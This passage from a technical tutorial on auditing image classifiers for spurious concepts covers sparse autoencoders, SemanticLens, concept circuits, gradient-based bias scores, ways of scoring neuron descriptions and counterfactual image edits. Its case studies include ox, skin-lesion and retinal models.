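$$\frac{\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation vector. A low value does not guarantee good features. Li's SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6 and for SigLIP left similar amounts unexplained, 10.5% and 9.6%, yet their features recurred at very different rates. And an overall average can hide a concept that occupies two patches in a few hundred images. It is therefore worth listing the images and patches with the largest errors and looking at them directly, since a concept that the SAE has no feature for may show up there.

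Another useful check is to feed the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activations and measure how the output changes. A drop in accuracy means that the SAE has lost information the model uses. Joseph and colleagues found that some reconstructions instead reduced the model's error, perhaps because they removed noise. For an audit, this could also be a drawback, because the SAE could have removed a shortcut that hurts the model on the test images.

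## Sorting the candidates to find the ones nobody expected

Extraction leaves the auditor with far more candidates than one person can practically review. The last feature layer of ResNet50v2 has 2,048 neurons, and Beattie and colleagues' sparse autoencoders had 16,384 features each. At one minute per feature, one person would need about seven working weeks to review one of these autoencoders.

Most units aren't worth a minute of the auditor's time, because they either respond to things the auditor expected or barely affect the output under audit. The units to look at first are those that matter to the output and match nothing on the auditor's list, so the auditor needs to measure both properties for every unit.

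### Comparing units with written lists

SemanticLens (Dreyer and colleagues, preprint January 2025, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) does the comparison with a second model, usually a version of CLIP. CLIP represents pictures and text in a shared space, so a program can compare a neuron's exemplars directly with a phrase such as "curved horns".

1. For each neuron $k$, collect the exemplars. The ImageNet experiments used 30 per neuron.
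2. Crop each image to the part that matters to the neuron. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation, produces a heatmap for a single neuron. The crop keeps every point whose value exceeds 1% of the heatmap's maximum. CRP was not available for vision transformers, so for those the researchers enlarged the map of token activations to the size of the image.
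3. Pass the crops $\mathcal{E}_k$ through the embedding model $F$ and average the results:

$$\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}F(x).$$

4. Write one list of valid concepts and another of known spurious ones. Put each phrase into templates such as "an image of ...", and embed the text.
5. Compute the neuron's alignment with each list. With $s$ for cosine similarity and $\mathbf{e}$ for the embedding of the template with nothing filled in,

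$$a_k^{\text{valid}}=\max_{\mathbf{v}\in V_{\text{valid}}}\big\{s(\mathbf{v},\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k)-s(\mathbf{e},\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k)\big\},$$

and $a_k^{\text{spur}}$ is the same quantity for the spurious list.

6. Use CRP again to compute how much the neuron contributes to the output for the class, and drop neurons whose highest contribution on any test image is small.

Subtracting the empty template's similarity corrects for the similarity that any picture has to any text. A positive $a_k^{\text{valid}}$ means that at least one valid phrase describes the exemplars better than the empty template does. A positive $a_k^{\text{spur}}$ is a warning that at least one spurious phrase does. If neither score is positive, the neuron is unexpected in Dreyer and colleagues' narrow sense.

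Zero is the natural cut-off, but the researchers also used 0.01 when labelling neurons for one class and 0.025 when labelling a whole network. Each alignment score is a maximum, so adding a phrase to a list can raise a neuron's score but never lower it. A longer list therefore flags fewer neurons, even if the added phrases are poor. An auditor should fix the lists before looking at the results and report how the flagged set changes with the cut-off.

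### A small worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four units contribute to the output "ox", and the auditor has computed each unit's best similarity to the valid list, the spurious list and the empty template.

| Unit | Best valid phrase | Best spurious phrase | Empty template | $a^{\text{valid}}$ | $a^{\text{spur}}$ | Relevance | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 (curved horns) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0 |
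| B | 0.20 | 0.28 (cart) | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.0108 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |

Dreyer and colleagues plot alignment and relevance together without combining them into one number. A simple way to get a ranking is to measure how far each unit falls short of the best valid match in the table, and multiply by relevance:

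$$\text{priority}_k=R_k\,(0.07-a_k^{\text{valid}}).$$

The inspection order is C, B, D, A. Units C and D match the lists about equally badly, but C matters far more to the output. Unit B already has a likely description, so the auditor can go straight to testing whether the model uses carts to recognise oxen.

This rule gives a priority of zero to any unit that matches a valid phrase well, even if it matches a spurious phrase just as well. The auditor should list such units separately. It is also sensible to merge near-duplicate units before dropping those with low relevance. Ten units that respond to the same thing and contribute 2.5% each would all fall below a cut-off of 2.8%, although together they might account for a quarter of the output.

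### The ox audit

For the ImageNet class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues began with more than 50 labels, including body parts, breeds, ploughing and Hinduism. Several important neurons in the last feature layer of ResNet50v2 matched none of them. These included neurons for watermarks and palm trees, and neuron 179, whose exemplars showed Indian people. ImageNet's ox pictures often show farmers ploughing with the animals.

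These neurons also contribute to other classes. The neuron for Indian people is highly relevant to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", the palm tree neuron to "thatch", "bell cote" and "swim trunk", and the watermark neuron to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". Listing the affected classes helps in deciding what to inspect, because a concept that is relevant to unrelated classes is unlikely to be part of the definition of any of them.

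The labels for "ox" had no word for palm trees, people or lettering. The same work uses a longer list to describe whole networks, and that list includes "palm", "man" and "lettering texture". If the researchers had used the longer list for "ox", the same neurons might well have received a label, and the researchers would have had less reason to look at them.

The researchers then wrote the two lists for the formal audit, with 16 valid concepts and 19 spurious ones, and kept only neurons that reached a relevance of at least 2.8% on some test image. The spurious list included palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, which people had already found by looking at the unmatched neurons. The audit's finding that ResNet50v2 relies on these concepts is therefore not a separate discovery, but it does show that the method can attach a listed phrase to the right neuron without further help.

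VGG-16 also relied on carts and savanna, but not on palm trees, and its reliance was more spread out across neurons. Its most relevant neuron reached 8.0%, compared with 60.8% in ResNet50v2.

To test how spurious features affect the model's output, the researchers used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures containing only those features. They compared the model's "ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real ox photographs. With one feature at a time (a palm tree, an Indian person or a cart), the AUROC was above 0.98, so the model almost always gave the real ox a higher score. With all three in one picture, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the generated pictures. An auditor who tested each feature alone would have underestimated the problem.

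The comparison with VGG-16 supports the sorting. Both models fell below 0.9 on pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart in savanna. When palm trees replaced the savanna, ResNet50v2 responded much more strongly than VGG-16, as the neurons' alignments had suggested. However, an image generator may have learned the same association as the classifier and add something ox-like to the scene, so a person should check the pictures.

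Elsewhere, the paper also uses the number 179 for a "long fur" neuron, which depends on a grass concept in the layer below and seems to respond to long-furred animals on green grass. If the repeated number is not a mistake, neuron 179 responds to both concepts, and a single label would hide one of them.

### Twenty-six more classes

The researchers extended the audit to 26 other ImageNet classes, most with about 15 valid phrases. They found spurious or background concepts among the ten most relevant neurons for every class. Snow contributed to "shovel", a child to "screwdriver", and a Black person to "steel drum". They had also found a neuron for dark skin by searching ResNet50v2's neurons with the query "person".

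Fifteen phrases cannot cover everything that legitimately helps to recognise a sports car, so any good classifier will probably have some relevant neurons that match the list badly. Finding such neurons in every class is therefore less striking than it sounds. The individual examples are better evidence, because snow is not part of what makes something a shovel.

The lists also contain mistakes in the other direction. The valid list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", and the one for "pier" includes "open water view". A snow neuron would count as valid evidence for a fox, although the same paper treats snow as spurious for a shovel. Someone describing a typical photograph instead of the object can easily write phrases like these. For each phrase, the auditor should ask whether the object would still be the same kind of thing without the feature described.

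Some units are legitimate for one class and surprising for another. Neuron 485 in the older ResNet50 responds to a spotted burrito texture, which the model uses to recognise both burritos and German shorthaired pointers. The auditor therefore has to compute relevance separately for each class to decide whether such a unit belongs on the inspection list.

### Skin lesions

The medical audit used a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. General-purpose CLIP models may handle such images poorly, so the researchers used a version of CLIP that others had trained on skin lesions. They took the valid concepts largely from dermatologists' ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). The list of spurious concepts contained hairs, plasters, red skin, rulers, dark corners and pen marks, which earlier studies had reported in this kind of data.

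The audit found neurons for valid concepts, such as the blue-white veil seen in some melanomas, but also for a measurement scale (neuron 403), blue plasters (508) and red skin (272). The plaster and red-skin neurons contributed strongly to "other", meaning not melanoma, while the scale neuron contributed slightly more to "melanoma". A plaster beside a real melanoma might therefore make the model more likely to miss it. These artefacts were all listed beforehand, so the audit tests whether the method can locate known problems, not whether it can find new ones.

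The attempted repair showed that the sorting had not isolated all of the model's reliance on red skin. The researchers labelled 40 of the layer's 512 neurons as spurious and removed them. Accuracy on clean images rose a little, but adding a red tint to images of other lesions still lowered the pruned model's accuracy by more than 20%. The model became much less sensitive only after it was retrained with artefacts pasted at random onto the training images. Either other neurons responded to red skin without matching the phrase, or the response was mixed into neurons that also detect legitimate features.

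### How reliable are the matches?

A wrong match can put a unit in the wrong group, so Dreyer and colleagues tested the labels separately. They generated 40 pictures for each possible label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the neuron. A label scored 1 if its pictures activated the neuron the most, and 0 if they activated it the least.

For 200 neurons in the last layer of ResNet50v2, labels chosen from ImageNet class names scored 0.754 on average, compared with 0.055 for random labels. With a broader vocabulary of objects, parts, colours and textures, the score fell to 0.448. In the first block of the network, the same vocabulary scored 0.534, barely above the 0.505 for random labels. The lists are therefore least useful in early layers, where an auditor might expect to find simple properties such as a colour cast.

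In a model with many polysemantic units, such as VGG-16, the flagged set contains both those units and coherent concepts missing from the lists, such as a silvery-grey texture.

The paper's clarity score can help to separate the two. It is the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's embedded exemplars $\mathbf{v}_i$:

$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j).$$

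A unit with high clarity and no match probably responds to one thing that is missing from the lists, so it should come first. A related score estimates polysemanticity by splitting the exemplars into two clusters and measuring how different they are. The scores agreed fairly well with online participants' judgements, with correlations above 0.74. However, the scores also come from an embedding model, so a person might still see a common theme in exemplars with a low clarity score.

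### Concept circuits

Lists take time to write, and their quality depends on the writer. Two methods from 2026 instead try to pick out suspicious concepts from the model's behaviour, though both still need images with ordinary class labels.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for concepts that the model links strongly to a class but that seldom appear with it. They use cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder. A transformer layer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes each token. A transcoder's features predict the output of the MLP in their own layer and in all later ones. Its weights therefore describe how one feature feeds into another. The total weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

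$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle\sum_{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\,W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle,$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ is what $s$ writes into layer $l$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is what $t$ reads, and the sum covers the layers in between. Two features that never occur together can still have a large weight, so the method multiplies by the share of cases in which both are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(s\text{ and }t\text{ active})\;w_{s\to t}.$$

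The researchers tested these weights on 50 ImageNet classes. They took the ten concepts with the largest weights and replaced their activations with their averages. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22. Choosing the ten by $w$ alone lowered it only to 0.48, and choosing them by co-activation alone lowered it to 0.50. When the ten were chosen by the combined weight, accuracy also fell from 0.70 to 0.44 for an ImageNet-trained transformer and from 0.76 to 0.62 for DINO. The combined weight therefore seems a reasonable guide to which concepts the models use.

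To find spurious concepts for a class, the researchers first pick the concept $t$ with the most influence on that class's output. They then collect pictures of the class from the ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome datasets and count how often each earlier concept is active together with $t$. They treat concepts with a high weight but low co-activation as possibly spurious. The reasoning is that the model learned the link from biased training data, whereas the mixed collection shows how often the two concepts really occur together.

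In the ImageNet-trained transformer, this method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported in 2023. The matches are encouraging, but the paper shows results for only these two classes. It does not report how many flagged concepts were false alarms or how many known shortcuts the method missed.

The two criteria also conflict somewhat, because $\hat w$ already includes a co-activation factor. Suppose one concept has a weight of 2 and is active with the target 5% of the time, while another has a weight of 0.2 and is active with it 60% of the time. Their adjusted weights are 0.10 and 0.12, so the first concept ranks lower despite having ten times the weight. Using different images for the two co-activation figures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The paper also gives no cut-offs for "high" and "low".

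This sorting would miss a shortcut that nearly always appears with the class. Chen and colleagues call concepts with high weight and high co-activation "causal", but water behind a ship would meet both criteria. Including ImageNet makes the comparison collection less independent, because the model was trained on it.

The paper's strongest quantitative result does not test the discovery of unexpected concepts. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, removing background concepts raised a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy on waterbirds over land from 0.48 to 0.71. The researchers chose these concepts by comparing images with water backgrounds to images with land backgrounds, so they had to know already that the background was the problem.

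### Gradient probes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) starts from the model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate land birds with vegetation. It will tend to miss land birds photographed over water and to mistake waterbirds among bamboo for land birds. Adding the vegetation concept would correct the first kind of mistake, and removing it would correct the second. A legitimate concept such as beak shape should behave differently, because it is present even in the land birds that the classifier misses.

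For each class, the method cuts patches from the images that the model assigned to it and applies non-negative matrix factorisation to their activations. This gives a small bank of concepts, ten per class for Waterbirds. For each misclassified image with activation $\mathbf{a}$ and true label $y$, it then takes one step that reduces the model's error:

$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-d\,\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}L(h(\mathbf{a}),y).$$

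Here $h$ is the rest of the model, $L$ is the loss and $d$ is the step size. The model's weights do not change. The method works out which concepts are active before and after the step. $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed images in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of false alarms in which the step switches the concept off, minus the share in which it switches it on. The bias score is their average:

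$$S=\tfrac12\,(E_{\text{FN}}+E_{\text{FP}}).$$

For example, if the step switches vegetation on in 7 of 10 missed land birds and off in 5 of 8 false alarms, with no changes the other way, then $S=\tfrac12(0.7+0.625)\approx0.66$. The researchers flag concepts with $S$ above 0.55.

On Waterbirds, the exemplars of flagged concepts were on average more than 80% background. They showed dense vegetation for land birds and open water for waterbirds. Some concepts were less stable, with a foliage concept appearing in about half of the training runs and a coastline concept in about a fifth.

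In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the model had to recognise blond hair, and gender was the planted shortcut. The flagged concepts, which included lips, eye make-up, foreheads and hair, correlated only weakly with gender (0.163 on average, against 0.124 for the others). Gender shows in many parts of a face, so a method that works on small patches has trouble finding a single direction for it.

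The researchers also suppressed the flagged concepts and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut. As a control, they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table includes models trained on coloured handwritten digits (Coloured MNIST), only some of which had learned a colour shortcut.

| Model | Images for the audit | No change | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
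|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | same shortcut | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | same shortcut | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits, shortcut learned | same shortcut | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Coloured digits, shortcut learned | no shortcut | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Coloured digits, no shortcut learned | no shortcut | 88.3% | 75.5% | 81.5% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the score picks out concepts that matter. The digit results are less reassuring, since suppression made the biased models worse, perhaps because colour and shape shared directions. In models that had learned no shortcut, the method still flagged about one or two concepts on average, out of eight for each of ten digits. Vitry and colleagues' claim that it does not hallucinate bias where none exists is therefore too strong at their cut-off of 0.55, though they report that no concept in these models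 scored above 0.7.

The researchers set the cut-off using datasets where they knew the shortcut, so an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut can't check it the same way. CelebA is a fairer test in this respect because they reused the Waterbirds settings there.

The averaging can also hide one-sided shortcuts. A copyright tag that occurs almost only on horse pictures will make the model miss many horses without tags, but it will cause few false alarms because other pictures rarely carry it. If $E_{\text{FP}}$ is zero, $S$ cannot exceed 0.5, so the method will never flag the tag at a threshold of 0.55. An auditor should therefore look at the two terms separately. Something similar may have happened with the digit nine, whose planted colour was grey. No run flagged a concept for it, and the researchers suggest that the model treated grey as the default and hardly encoded it.

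Legitimate concepts can also score highly. The reasoning assumes that a missed image still contains the real evidence for its class, but a bird's head may be behind a branch. The step would then switch on the beak concept, just as it would a spurious one. One concept the method flagged for "blond" consists of patches of long blond hair. The researchers think it may represent length more than colour, but the patches are not enough to confirm this.

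Finally, the method relies on the model's mistakes, and a very accurate model makes few. Informative mistakes are also rare if the shortcut holds in the audit images. The auditor then has to collect images in which the shortcut fails, which is difficult without knowing what the shortcut is.

### When the sorting misses something

A concept missing from the written list is often easy to spot, because a highly relevant unit matches nothing on the list and its exemplars share an obvious theme, as the palm tree neuron's did. The omission is more dangerous when the unit matches a similar phrase that is on the list. For example, a unit that responds to furry animals on grass could match "fur texture" and pass as valid. To look for such cases, the auditor can inspect the uncropped exemplars of a few of the most relevant units that did match a valid phrase, and check whether the images share something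 the phrase doesn't describe.

The auditor can also test the list directly by removing a phrase whose units are known, such as "curved horns", and repeating the sorting. The horn units should now appear among the unexpected ones. If they match another phrase instead, the list is too broad to reveal a forgotten concept of that kind.

An embedding model that shares a bias with the audited model is harder to detect. If both learned from web pictures of oxen in ploughed fields, the embedding of a bare field could lie close to that of a phrase about oxen, and a unit that responds to the background would look legitimate. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the embedding model can distort the analysis. One sign is a unit that matches a valid phrase although its crops don't show the thing described. Another is disagreement between embedding models, so the auditor should repeat the matching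 with one that learned from different data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the match is sound, since most large collections of captioned images come from the web and could share the same bias.

Sometimes the embedding model has no representation of the concept. A person may see that all of a unit's exemplars have the same faint scanner lines, while CLIP's embeddings reflect only the varied objects behind them. The unit then has low alignment with both lists and low clarity, so it looks like a meaningless polysemantic unit. If this happens to many units in a layer, the auditor should suspect the embedding model before the audited one. A specialised embedding model may help, as it did for skin lesions. Where none exists, Dreyer and colleagues suggest using the audited model itself, but then the embedding model has all the same blind spots as the audited one.

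Position needs a separate check because cropping discards it. A tag in the bottom-left corner and a tag in the middle produce similar crops, and the border padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues found behind the aeroplane class might crop to a plain strip. The heatmaps, however, highlight the same place in picture after picture. The auditor should save each crop's coordinates and compare them across exemplars, even for units whose crops show nothing recognizable.

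## Working out what a concept without a name responds to

Sorting leaves the auditor with units that matter for the output but match no phrase on either list. The auditor can identify some of these at a glance, as with the palm tree neuron. For the others, the auditor has to write a description and then test its accuracy.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a description as a verbal approximation of the function from an image to the unit's activation. A good description therefore lets someone who has never seen the activations predict them, both for images that activate the unit and for images that leave it inactive.

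### A procedure for one unit

1. Split the images into two parts, one for writing the description and one for testing it.
2. Sort the first part by activation. Look at about ten images from each of several bands, from the strongest down to the barely active, and at some that leave the unit inactive.
3. Collect near misses, meaning images that resemble the exemplars but do not activate the unit. If the exemplars show dogs on grass, look for dogs indoors and for grass without dogs.
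4. Write a description that covers both sides, such as "a furry animal against grass, but not grass alone".
5. Give the description to somebody who has not seen the activations. Ask them to predict, for each image in the second part, whether the unit is active.
6. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The second step matters because the strongest exemplars can be atypical. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) gives the example of a feature for hypochromasia, or weak staining, in tissue slides. Such a feature may respond most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. An auditor who saw only those slides would call it a "blank slide" unit.

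In layers that output negative values, the auditor should also look at the images with the most negative activations, because a negative activation can push the model towards a prediction too (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *MICLIP*).

### Scores that catch a bad description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the scoring problem with six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three, so the right description is "pet".

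| Description | Share of active images that fit it | Share of fitting images that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of images that are active and fit the description, divided by the number that are active, fit the description, or both. In many human evaluations, raters see the exemplars and judge whether the description fits. This measures only the share of active images that fit the description, so "animal" scores as well as "pet" for a concept that responds to pets. Measuring only the share of fitting images that are active would give "cat" a perfect score, even though it is too narrow.

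The researchers tested 18 scores by randomly deleting half of a correct description's labels or doubling their number. A sound score should fall in both cases, and five reliably did: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two shares in the table.

AUROC failed because it gives high scores to overly broad descriptions of units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and its description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the images the description fits are wrong, so the overlap is 0.5. The AUROC is still 0.9995, because the 10 errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 images on which the unit is inactive.

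Rare units are also expensive to test, since a random sample may contain no example of the concept at all. A common shortcut is to take half the sample from the top of the activation range and half at random, but this again makes the score too kind to broad descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead draw informative images more often and correct for it afterwards. If $N$ is the number of images and $q_i$ the probability of drawing image $i$, they estimate the correlation as

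$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{Nq_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i ,$$

where $S$ is the sample, $\bar a_i$ is the standardised activation and $\bar c_i$ the standardised human rating of whether the concept is present. An image that was twice as likely to enter the sample counts half as much. This cut the labelling cost about thirtyfold.

They used it to compare five automatic methods on 200 neurons from two ImageNet models. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance in a unit's activations. CLIP-Dissect, which simply matches activations to a word list, averaged 0.16, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which are built on large language models, averaged about 0.12. Rater errors, which affected about 13% of labels in a trial, probably lowered all the figures somewhat.

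The researchers suspect that the language-model methods did badly partly because they use only the images with the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too narrow. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. The researchers also expect language models to do better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw neurons, since each feature should respond to fewer things.

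### Descriptions written by multimodal models

People can't write descriptions for thousands of features. One way to automate this is to generate explanations from image captions. In Chiaburu and colleagues' pipeline, a model captions each image patch, and a language model uses the captions and their activation scores, from 0 to 10, to write an explanation. It then predicts activations from that explanation. For one feature, the captions described a grassy field (activation 5) and a cloudy sky with a "serene and peaceful" atmosphere (activation 6). The language model never sees the images, so it can't recover details missing from the captions, which would probably omit faint scanner lines.

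Meissen and colleagues give a multimodal model, GPT-4.1, one set of images in which the feature is active and another in which it is not, and the model returns a short label for the difference. In a separate step, GPT-4.1 receives only the label and new images, and judges whether the concept is present in each. The study measures the label's faithfulness by how well these judgements agree with the feature's real activity, and calls this measure semantic label quality (SLQ). Each test uses up to 100 active and 100 inactive images, so guessing gives an F1 of about 50%.

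The study covers synthetic faces, slides of head and neck tumours, and satellite pictures. Showing 24 examples instead of one raised F1 on faces from 48% to 61%, and by about four and six points on the other two datasets. Labels for faces improved when the examples came from the top fifth or tenth of the active range, while labels for tumours and satellite pictures were better with examples from roughly the upper half. Using only the most extreme images lowered F1 on those two datasets by about six points.

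The choice of comparison images also mattered:

| Comparison images | Faces | Tumour slides | Satellite pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random inactive images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Most similar real images | 59.7% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Surprisingly, similar real images did worse than none, even though they are meant to be near misses. The researchers suggest that real pictures differing in only one concept are rare. The pipeline also had no way to reject the closest picture when it differed in too many ways, as a person could.

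To check the measure, the researchers ran the pipeline on probes for 14 known face attributes. Its labels scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% of the true names. But some labels were wrong, such as "Dark/Black Lipstick" for the red lipstick probe and "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" for the dark hair probe. The pipeline did worse on sparse autoencoder features. For 281 of the 512 face features, neither random nor generated comparison images produced a label with an F1 above 75%. The faces were aligned and computer-generated, so an auditor with ordinary photographs should expect many features without a good label.

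A high SLQ score can also be misleading. The test sets contain equal numbers of active and inactive images, so they understate how common false alarms would be among the images GPT-4.1 picks out in ordinary use. Suppose GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present in 90% of active images and 10% of inactive ones. In a balanced test, 90% of the images it picks out are active. If the feature is active on 1% of ordinary images, that share falls to about 8%. GPT-4.1 also judged labels it had written itself, so it may interpret an odd phrase the same way it used it when another reader would not.

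More seriously, a wrong label can score well if it often occurs together with the true concept. Let $\phi$ be the F1 with which a feature tracks its true concept, and $c$ the share of cases in which the true concept and the wrong label coincide. Meissen and colleagues show that the wrong label scores about $c\phi$. With $c=0.9$ and $\phi=0.95$ this is 0.86, which is higher than the score of the correct label for a feature with $\phi=0.8$. "Snow" would score very well as a label for a husky feature if nearly every husky stood in snow and few other animals did.

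### Editing the picture

To separate the two descriptions, the auditor needs a picture in which only what one of them describes has changed. More photographs of huskies in snow won't provide that, but the auditor can now generate such a picture. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) do so in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* by editing the activations and turning them back into an image.

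The method encodes the picture as a vector $\mathbf{z}$ and reads off $c_k$, the amount of concept $k$ in it. It replaces this with $c_k'$, the largest or smallest amount found in a set of real images, by moving along the concept's direction $\mathbf{v}_k$:

$$\mathbf{z}'=\mathbf{z}+(c_k'-c_k)\,\mathbf{v}_k .$$

A diffusion decoder, an image generator trained to draw pictures from such vectors, then renders $\mathbf{z}'$. To keep the rest of the picture the same, the method finds the noise from which the decoder would reproduce the original and starts from that noise. Finally, it encodes the new picture to check that the amount of the concept moved in the intended direction. The method doesn't need a slow search for each image. On a simple test dataset, it made about 48 edited pictures per second, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for methods that search.

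The researchers applied this to a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, using directions from a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features. CLIP-Dissect had already named the features, but the before-and-after pairs showed that several of the names were misleading. Editing the feature called "bin" changed the body of the railway car. The feature called "tracks" responded to a central view down a receding track, rather than to rails anywhere in the picture. An auditor who relied on the names would have dismissed the first feature as noise and misunderstood the second.

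However, the "tracks" edits often redrew the whole scene, sometimes leaving no railway car, so an auditor can't tell which change belongs to the concept. Encoding the new picture confirms only that the intended amount changed and doesn't rule out other changes. The researchers also chose which pairs to display, so an auditor should look at a random selection of pairs as well.

Edits work best for things that can be added or removed, which is how Meissen and colleagues explain why generated counterfactuals helped with faces but not with tumours or satellite pictures. It is easy to imagine a face without glasses, but less clear what a satellite picture of open water should show without the water.

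### A concept found first and named afterwards

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, describe neurons that few people would have thought to look for. While going through the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they found fifteen neurons in one layer that seemed to respond most strongly to small regions with fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. The name refers to spatial frequency, which is high in fine texture because brightness changes quickly across the image.

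The researchers began with optimised images, which a program makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Even when they set the program to produce varied images, the contrast between fine and smooth texture remained.

Many of the neuron's exemplars from the training images showed a sharp object, such as a microphone's grille or a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. But the neuron also responded to brushed metal beside a shiny screen on a music player, and to the text of a watermark. The simpler description "blurred background" was therefore too narrow, and "object boundary" was wrong because some exemplars had no boundary between objects.

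Next, the researchers drew artificial patterns with a different frequency on each side, and varied the pattern's angle and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. This experiment tested a prediction from the description on images that nobody had chosen for their high activations.

The researchers then used the network's weights to explain how the neurons work. The neurons' inputs from the layer below fall into two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Each detector combines the same two groups in a different arrangement. Fine texture excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, while coarse texture does the opposite. The weights are the most convincing evidence for the description because they do not depend on which pictures the researchers looked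 at. Similar neurons also appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, at roughly the same relative depth.

There is no score on randomly chosen photographs, so it is unclear how much of the neurons' everyday activity the description captures. None of this identifies the training images that produced the detectors.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

A network can also predict a familiar property from visual evidence that no one has named. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.97, although eye specialists had not known that it was visible there. Heatmaps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but they did not show what differs there between men and women.

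Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning*, tested their model on a small outside dataset. It predicted sex correctly for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. The fovea may therefore carry some of the information about sex, though diseased eyes can also differ from healthy ones in other ways.

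Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, came closest to the procedure above. They studied visual explanations of a network, wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, and tested them on new images. Nine were confirmed, and five of those were confirmed again on another dataset. In male eyes, the vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Ophthalmologists who had been at chance level in identifying a patient's sex became clearly better after training on these features.

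So people can now see some of the differences between the two groups of eyes. But these are average differences, and finding them does not show that a network relies on them or that they are enough to reach 0.97. None of the five concerns the fovea. An auditor should therefore record this concept as partly explained.

### Too narrow, too broad, or several things at once

If a unit has several triggers, a description of only one is too narrow, and a group of the images that activate the unit will not fit it. The auditor can sort the exemplars into groups, describe each group, and test the combined description, such as "a cat's face or the front of a car". Linear Explanations does something similar with weighted sums like "3 × dog + 2 × cat". In an automatic test on ResNet-50 neurons, using class names and an average of 4.4 names per neuron instead of one raised the correlation from 0.18 to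 0.29.

Every added phrase lets the description cover more of the images that activate the unit, so the auditor should keep a phrase only if it improves the score on new images. *DUNE* (2026) instead splits the unit into subunits that are easier to describe. Its examples include a language-model neuron that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. That neuron had already scored 0.93 on an automatic interpretability test, so a high score does not rule out that a unit has several triggers.

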